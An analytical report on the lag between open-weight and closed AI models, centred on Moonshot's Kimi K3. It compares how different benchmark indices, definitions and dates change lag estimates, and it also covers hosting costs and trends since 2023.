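Hosting cost is the cost of the computing needed to run a model. Outsiders can estimate it for an open-weight model by renting the machines, but only the developer knows it for a closed one. Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and can produce 18 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens then costs $1.33 if the server is always busy, but $13.33 if it is busy a tenth of the time. A company with steady demand can therefore save money by running its own model, while one with occasional demand would usually do better to pay a host. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was infrastructure and computing costs,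 which 27% named.

Hosts compete to run the same open-weight model, which should keep prices fairly close to the cost of computing. Competition also gives hosts a reason to save money by storing the weights with less precision, which can reduce the model's accuracy. The cheapest host may therefore be selling a slightly worse version of the model than the one that was benchmarked. Artificial Analysis tests how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.

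A company can also sell below cost to win customers. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists K2 Horizon and Command A+ at $0.00 per task, although running them costs money. DeepSeek may have subsidized its spring prices as well. Its later price increase doesn't prove that it did, since a company may raise an already profitable price when demand is strong.

A buyer choosing a model for this month can use the list price, even if the developer subsidizes it. The hosting cost is a better guide for someone planning years ahead or estimating what attackers could afford, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model at that cost, whatever its developer charges.

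## Kimi K3: one model and many different lags

The estimates so far used different tests and definitions, and usually different models, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 are easier to compare because several people measured the same model at the same time. Within days of its announcement on July 16, 2026, estimates of its backward-looking lag ranged from about one to six months.

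Most of that difference came from the choice of test. Counted the same way from the same day, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI figure is the better guide to general ability, and Epoch AI's later score for the model supports it.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that they take up 1.56 terabytes and that seven hosting companies were already offering the model. Few people could run it themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips.

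### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement, lists 35 benchmark results. scaling01 counted how often Kimi K3 beat each of the main closed models:

| Closed model | Released before Kimi K3 by | Kimi K3's wins out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 |

If winning more than half of the tests counts as catching up, Kimi K3 had caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week old. But Fable 5 was a month older than GPT-5.6 Sol and still ahead of Kimi K3, so the lag was 37 days. Moonshot itself wrote that Kimi K3 trailed both models overall.

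The list contains fewer than 35 separate tests because five appear twice, with and without tools. Three of the tests are Moonshot's own, and they account for two of Kimi K3's 12 wins over Fable 5. Two other wins were by less than half a point. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own harness on most of the coding tests and copied many of the other models' scores from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, at least, the harness made little difference, since Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's.

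The missing tests are a bigger problem. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 results are for vision or for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. The list has no tests of long documents, hacking, pure reasoning or advanced mathematics, and doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs. When Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath test, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was also far behind the best closed models at hacking.

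### How the Artificial Analysis index works

The company behind the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index chooses both the tests and their weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1, which it used for Kimi K3 in July:

| Kind of test | Benchmarks and their weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (professional work) 20%, τ³-Bench Banking 14% | 34% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 16%, SciCode 8% | 24% |
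| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, AA-Omniscience 12%, GPQA 6% | 30% |
| Long documents | AA-LCR 6% | 6% |
| Physics research | CritPt 6% | 6% |

Agent and coding tests make up 58% of the index, and no test is devoted to mathematics.

Changing an index's weights can turn an improvement into a decline. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, contributes two scores to the index, one for accuracy (weighted 8%) and one for not making up answers (4%). According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3's accuracy was 46%, up from 33% for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. With the published weights, these two changes add 0.6 points to Kimi K3's index score. If the two weights were swapped, the same changes would subtract 0.4 points.

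scaling01 also objects that the index ignores difficulty, so a point on an easy test counts as much as a point on a hard one with the same weight. The analyst considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general capability.

Kimi K3's strength on agent tasks doesn't seem to come only from training on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose tasks are all private. Kimi K3 came second, 31 Elo points behind Fable 5, so it should win about 46% of direct comparisons. But it averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Clark still suspects that Moonshot tuned the model for benchmarks in a way that made it more brittle. Private tasks can't rule that out, because Moonshot could have trained on similar ones.

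### From a score of 57 to a lag

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder reports scores of 56 for Opus 4.8, released on May 28, and 60 for Fable 5, released on June 9. The closed frontier therefore passed 57 on June 9, 37 days before Kimi K3's announcement. Counting from Opus 4.8 instead gives a lag of 49 days. These two figures correspond to the ends of scaling01's range of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

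Interpolation gives a figure in between. A score of 57 is a quarter of the way from 56 to 60, so the notional date is a quarter of the way through the 12 days between the two releases, or three days after the first. That date is May 31, which makes the lag 46 days, or 1.5 months.

The bracket is narrow only because Anthropic released two record-setting models within 12 days. It doesn't account for error in the scores. If Kimi K3 had scored 55.5, it would have been between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 55 and came out on April 23, and the bracket would have been 1.6 to 2.8 months.

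scaling01 also fitted a curve to each country's record scores. The curves are S-shaped because the index can't go above 100, and the Chinese one was 2.9 months behind the American one. Kimi K3 did better than earlier Chinese models would have suggested, so the fitted lag is longer than the bracket.

The Chinese curve, if extrapolated, passes the American one in late 2027, while the analyst's lines for ECI never cross. Neither result is a reliable forecast, but the difference shows how much extrapolations depend on the choice of index.

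### Estimating Kimi K3's ECI

Epoch AI had no ECI score for Kimi K3 at first, so scaling01 estimated one from its Artificial Analysis score. The two indices are closely related, but one is limited to the range from 0 to 100 and the other has no limits. The conversion therefore starts with the logit, which stretches both ends of a limited scale:

logit = ln(index / (100 − index))

Going from 50 to 57 on the index raises the logit by 0.28, while going from 90 to 97 raises it by 1.28. The analyst then fitted a straight line between the logits and the ECI scores of models that had both. Using logits instead of the raw index reduced the average error by 37%. The logit is almost linear around 57, so Kimi K3's own score didn't require the correction. But the fit also includes old, weak models near the bottom of the scale, which would distort the line without it.

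The result was 158.3, with an 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the interval covers more than six months of progress, so the conversion alone couldn't show whether Kimi K3 was one month or seven months behind.

Epoch AI's first test results arrived while scaling01 was still writing. The analyst combined them with some of Moonshot's own results to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), and used it in place of the earlier conversion because they expected it to be more accurate. In data from September 1, Epoch AI scores Kimi K3 at 157.3. The discarded conversion was closer to that score, off by 1.0 point compared with 1.8 for the preliminary ECI.

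The table shows the lag in months on the day of the announcement:

| How the lag is counted | Artificial Analysis index (57) | Preliminary ECI (155.5) | September ECI (157.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the closed model above | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Interpolated | 1.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| From the closed model below | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Fitted trends | 2.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The last figure in the bottom row compares Kimi K3's own score with Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, which passed 157.3 around February 10. The other two figures in that row compare a Chinese trend with an American one.

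The bracket didn't change between the preliminary and September scores, because both put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. This was partly luck, since the interpolated lag of 5.27 months implies that the preliminary score was less than a tenth of a point above GPT-5.3 Codex's. If it had been slightly below, the bracket would have been 5.3 to 7.1 months.

The September score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. Counting from the first closed model to score above each end gives a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months. The true uncertainty is smaller, because errors in ECI tend to shift models' scores in the same direction.

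### Why the two indices disagree

The obvious explanation is that Kimi K3 is better at the tests in the Artificial Analysis index than at those in ECI. But it was about level with Opus 4.8 on both:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | ECI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 55 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 56 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 57 | 157.3 |
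| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 59 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 60 | 162.5 |

The difference comes mainly from how the indices rate OpenAI's models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 4.8 set a record in late May, so a model at its level was less than two months behind. On ECI, Opus 4.8 never held the top score, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored higher in March, and GPT-5.5 also scored higher. A model at Opus 4.8's level was therefore more than four months behind on ECI.

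Describing Kimi K3 as "about as good as Opus 4.8" is therefore more robust than giving its lag in months. The indexes disagreed again in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model beat GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, although GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on ECI that month.

ECI is the better choice for general capability because it covers more kinds of tests, including hard mathematics, and adjusts for their difficulty. The shorter lag is more relevant for a company that wants an agent to do office work. Lambert judged in Interconnects that Kimi K3 had cut the lag from a debated six to nine months to roughly three to five. His estimate fits the ECI bracket better than the Artificial Analysis one.

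### A forward-looking lag, step by step

To forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, scaling01 needed a target score and a line to extend.

Epoch AI had no ECI score for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had published one on its own version of the scale. The analyst converted that score to 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, and two other people's conversions gave 161 and 161.5. A score of 161 was plausible because Fable 5, which the analyst thought was probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, scored 160 at the time.

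A simple version of the forecast starts from Kimi K3's preliminary score and uses Moonshot's own rate of improvement, which scaling01 put at 13.8 points a year:

remaining wait = (161 − 155.5) / 13.8 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months

Mythos Preview was 3.3 months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the forward-looking lag is about 8 months. It would be 6.5 months starting from the September score of 157.3.

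The analyst extended fitted lines instead. The line for all Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot's line reaches it in December 2026, after 8.6 months, and Z.ai's line reaches it after 8.8 months. These forecasts contradict each other, because China's best model can't reach a level later than Moonshot's does. The 11-month figure can be right only if Moonshot and Z.ai slow down, or if their recent progress was unusually fast.

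The published range of 8.7 to 14.4 months is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the target score of 161 were certain. The interval around that score is 8 points wide, which is seven months of progress at Moonshot's rate. Epoch AI has since raised Fable 5's score to 162.5, so 161 may be too low for Mythos Preview as well.

Another way to check the forecast is to see how long open-weight models took to reach earlier closed records. This table uses Epoch AI's September scores and the date of Kimi K3's announcement:

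| Closed record | Released | First open-weight model at that level | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | March 2026 | None by September 1 | More than 5.9 |

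The five completed waits average about seven months. Most are longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag because the model passed several records at once, some of them long-standing. An 11-month wait for Mythos Preview would be longer than any of these five.

Later evidence suggests that 11 months was too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally capable, an open-weight model reached that level in under seven months. But Artificial Analysis built that index, and Kimi K3 was about three months closer to the frontier on the company's main index than on ECI. Epoch AI's September data don't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't show whether it reached 161.

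### Tests, definitions and dates

The next table changes one choice at a time:

| What changes | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Tests: from the Artificial Analysis index to ECI | From 1.2 to 4.4 months |
| Counting: from the closed model above to fitted trends, on preliminary ECI | From 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| Date: from the announcement to the release of the weights, on ECI | From 4.4 to 4.7 months |
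| Date: from the announcement to September 1, on ECI | From 4.4 to 5.9 months |

The forward-looking figure of 11 months differs from the others because it measures something else, not because of any disagreement about how good Kimi K3 was.

The 11 days between the announcement and the release of the weights matter more when the lag is short. They add 30% to the 37-day lag on the Artificial Analysis index but only 8% to the 133-day lag on ECI. The score gap can change much more in those 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, three days before Kimi K3's weights came out. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 63, after an update that had raised scores slightly. Its release therefore widened the gap from 3 points to about 6.

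Developers also hold back finished models for different lengths of time, which release dates don't show. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the real lag.

Scores from different dates may not be on the same scale. Artificial Analysis made the coding tests harder in version 4.3 and raised the share of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) gives Kimi K3 44 points in October, down from 57 in July, with Claude Opus 5.5 leading at 58. Comparing Kimi K3's July score with Claude Opus 5.5's October score would suggest a gap of one point, but the gap in October was 14.

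Dates can also cause confusion when someone else reports a lag. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says the model reached a closed model's level within 93 days. The 93-day figure was Raschka's for December 3, about a month after Moonshot published the weights.

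## Whether the lag has shrunk since 2023

Published analyses differ on whether the lag is shrinking. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models were catching up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. In June 2026, the AI company Doubleword found that the average lag over 18 benchmarks was hardly changing, and Ihle's study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was growing.

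Open-weight models gained a lot of ground on closed ones between 2023 and the summer of 2024. No trend since then holds on every index, and the reported trends depend heavily on which model the chart starts with.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period. Developers work on a benchmark until their models have nearly solved it, then everyone moves on to a harder one. Lambert similarly writes in Interconnects that benchmarking shifts focus every 12 to 18 months.

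The SemiAnalysis researchers therefore used different benchmarks for each era. The first era has school mathematics and short programming problems, the second has competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, and the third has long tasks in software, web research and banking. They ran most of the tests themselves, then measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of the era:

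| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The agentic era has two rows because experts generally say it began with Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests.

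Gaps in composite score can't be compared between the two eras, because each era has its own scale. Within an era, the best score on each benchmark counts as 100, the other scores are percentages of it, and a model's composite score is the average of its percentages. Llama 2 70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the first era, and DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind at the start of the second.

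The scaling can also change which model is ahead. In an invented example, a closed model scores 80% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while an open-weight model scores 70% and 12%. The best scores so far are 90% and 15%. The closed model's composite is 77.8 and the open-weight model's is 78.9, so the open-weight model has caught up. Then a new model scores 30% on the hard test. The first two models' results haven't changed, but their composites are now 61.1 and 58.9, so the open-weight model is behind again. New record scores could still change the catch-up times for the agentic era, which hasn't ended.

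### Other starting and finishing lines

The halving trend is based on three eras, with one or two pairs of models in each. SemiAnalysis's own first-era data contain another pair. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 matched it 7.5 months later, in December, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5. That lag is shorter than the 8.5 months of the following era.

The 8.5-month lag may also be an overestimate. It is counted from the release of o1-preview, but Microsoft planned to withdraw that model from its cloud service in July 2025 and replace it with the full o1, according to its retirement schedule. If SemiAnalysis couldn't get o1-preview and tested the full o1 instead, the lag should be counted from December 2024. R1-0528 would then have taken 5.7 months to catch up, and the agentic era's lag of 4.8 to 6 months would hardly be an improvement.

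The third era has a similar problem. Cloutier and colleagues trace the success of AI agents to the general release of Anthropic's Claude Code in May 2025, but they start the era with Opus 4.5, released six months later. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than five months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed Opus 4 on software and hacking tests. Starting the era with Opus 4 would probably make the wait longer than 4.8 months.

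Epoch AI's index (ECI) provides a check using the same three closed models as starting points. In its May 2026 data, Mixtral 8x22B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after 13.6 months, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and GLM-5.1 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months. The lag still drops sharply after the first era, but it does not halve again after the second.

The choice of end point affects the trend as much as the choice of starting point. OpenAI's o3, which set a new ECI record in April 2025, also belongs to the reasoning era. No open-weight model passed it until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months later. If o3 represents the reasoning era instead of o1-preview, open-weight models took longer to catch up in that era than they had with GPT-4o.

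Part of the remaining drop comes from the faster pace of closed releases. SemiAnalysis calculates that the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives the lag in releases instead of months:

| Era | Time taken | Days between closed releases | Lag in releases |
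|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | about 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | 4.8 to 6 months | 51 | 2.9 to 3.6 |

By this rough count, open-weight models are no closer than before, which makes the halving weak evidence that open-weight developers are overtaking closed ones.

Cloutier and colleagues also consider the objection that safety testing now delays closed releases and makes the lag look shorter. They reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Even if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later. Both delays make the lag look shorter than it is, but they can't explain a downward trend if the delay was longer in 2023.

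SemiAnalysis also warns against relying on its own scores. Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on the firm's composite, but its staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

### A forecast of zero lag

Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, found in *Prediction* (2026) that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026, about six months after the article appeared.

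Dborin made the forecast mainly to show how unreliable it was. The same calculation on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, which had barely changed over time. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had risen moderately.

These results are compatible. A fall of 13 or 14 months in one of 18 lags lowers their average by only about 0.75 months, and a rise of 0.8 months in each of the other 17 cancels it. Coding counts for more in the Intelligence Index, where it made up 24% of version 4.1. The index's lag is also calculated from the combined score, so large gains in coding can lift an open-weight model past an older closed one even if the open-weight model is still behind in most other subjects.

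On the day the lag was predicted to reach zero, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. This isn't an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the forecast was for the Intelligence Index. But a closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, also led the Intelligence Index in October with a score of 58, so neither index supports a lag of zero.

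The projected date for the lag to reach zero was always sensitive to individual releases. In June 2026 yaroslavvb published a chart of the lag on the same index, showing 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. A line through the first two points reaches zero in mid-September 2026. Replacing the second point with GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, delays that date by half a year, to late March 2027.

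### Old models on new tests

Both of those lines start at the highest point of yaroslavvb's chart, and that point is doubtful. The chart plots the lag formula's result for 23 open-weight models, each of which beat all earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3 gets a lag of 9.8 months because the first closed model to reach its score was Claude 3 Opus, from early March 2024.

On ECI, Claude 3 Opus scored 6 points below DeepSeek-V3. The first closed models to score above DeepSeek-V3 were o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, so the lag was only 3.4 months. If that figure is right, most of the fall in the lag on yaroslavvb's chart disappears.

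The likely reason, according to a page accompanying the chart, is that the index applies the hard tests of 2026 to models from every year. Old models score so low on these tests that their order is noisy, and a few lucky answers can put a weaker model ahead. In one case, yaroslavvb manually overrode the index because it ranked a small model called Solar Mini above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, which were stronger models of the same period.

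The index has since become even less suitable for tracking long trends. Artificial Analysis's page *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1. Five of the nine tests in version 4.1 are gone, and the other four have been revised. Globaia switched its chart of AI progress to ECI in November 2026 because only the newest models had been rescored on version 5.

The Progress Index is better suited to long trends because Artificial Analysis based it on item response theory, the method behind ECI. The chart of open and closed models in the company's *AI Trends* now uses the index too.

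The next table compares the three indices. The middle column is from Raschka, and the ECI column uses the same formula with Epoch AI's scores from May and September. Lags are in months, counted to the day the weights came out. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Open-weight model | Released | Intelligence Index 4.1 | Progress Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | – | 2.3 | 1.1 |
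| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | – | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | – | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | – | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | – | 2.1 | – |

The lag has shrunk on the Intelligence Index, grown on ECI and shown no clear trend on the Progress Index. The Intelligence Index and the Progress Index come from the same company, yet Kimi K3's lag is twice as long on one as on the other.

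Raschka's series also includes Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been out for four weeks. A trend in the open-weight lag should include only models that led all others in that category when they came out. Adding Ergo to the Progress Index column would make the lag appear to jump from two months to almost six.

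### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or 16 months

Raschka put Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed frontier, but TIME, reporting on Epoch AI's 2024 study, wrote that the same model took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Depending on which estimate is used, open-weight models appear to have either nearly caught up by July 2024 or been more than a year behind.

Raschka looked for the first closed model that scored at least as high as Llama. OpenAI released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Meta released Llama, so GPT-4o was almost certainly that model. Epoch AI started with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and measured how long open models took to match it.

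The studies also used different tests, but ECI alone can produce both answers. In the May 2026 data Llama scores 129.05:

| Question | Closed model and its ECI score | Time before Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Which closed model first scored at least as high as Llama? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 33 days |
| The same, if a near-tie counts | GPT-4o, 128.9 | 71 days |
| How long did GPT-4's level stay closed? | GPT-4, 126.0 | 16.3 months |

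The 33-day and 71-day estimates differ because they use different indexes. GPT-4o scores 0.14 points below Llama on ECI, far less than the margin of error, and appears to score level with it or slightly above on the Progress Index. The much larger difference between 71 days and 16 months comes from different definitions of the lag.

That difference is so large because closed models had hardly improved. The closed frontier rose by only 3 points on ECI in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis attributes this to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Llama beat GPT-4 by 3 points, so it passed the closed models released over those 14 months.

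The backward-looking lag formula gives both results on successive days. On July 22, 2024, the best open-weight model on ECI was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.7. GPT-4 was the first closed model to score higher, so the lag was 16.3 months. On July 23, Meta released Llama, and the lag fell to 33 days.

A chart that begins before that day therefore shows a large fall, while one that begins with Llama, as the table of three indices does, misses most of it. The size of the drop is only approximate, because the uncertainty range around GPT-4's score runs from 121.5 to 134.0. If GPT-4's true score was a little lower, open-weight models had passed it some weeks before Llama.

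Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out. If GPT-4o was the first closed model in the data, the 71-day lag for Llama was also the longest the method could have produced. This limit wouldn't change the result on ECI, because all the closed models before GPT-4o scored lower than Llama.

### Which trends hold up

The lag shrank between 2023 and the summer of 2024 by every method tried here, including SemiAnalysis's composite, ECI and Arena's votes. In Arena's votes, the closed lead fell from 174 points to 7. The gap on ECI also shrank when measured in points instead of months. Llama 2 70B was 12.8 ECI points behind GPT-4 when Meta released it in July 2023, and a year later Llama 3.1 405B was 1 point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

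Much of that narrowing in points was temporary. The average gap in the first months of 2026 was 8 points, closer to the 2023 figure than to the low of 2024. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones has stayed shorter, however, because closed models now gain the same number of points in less time. Each closed record set on ECI after GPT-4 that open-weight models have matched took them about nine months or less to match.

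Claims that the lag has kept shrinking since 2024 are much weaker. The second halving that SemiAnalysis reports disappears with a different index or starting model, and the drop in the lag on the Intelligence Index depends mostly on DeepSeek-V3's doubtful score. The lag that AISI measures in hacking has shrunk, but mainly on short tasks.

Claims that the lag has grown also depend on the starting date. Ihle's curves rise from a low point in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's averages rose only from three months to four, well within the margin of error. ECI's release-day lags support some growth since R1, but the lag on the Progress Index, which has fewer published figures, fell over the same period.

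Coding is the field where open-weight models are most likely to have kept catching up, since Dborin found that their lag there fell from 15 months to one or two. But the evidence comes largely from well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were both well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. Nobody has tracked the lag on private programming tests over a long period and published the results, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar code.
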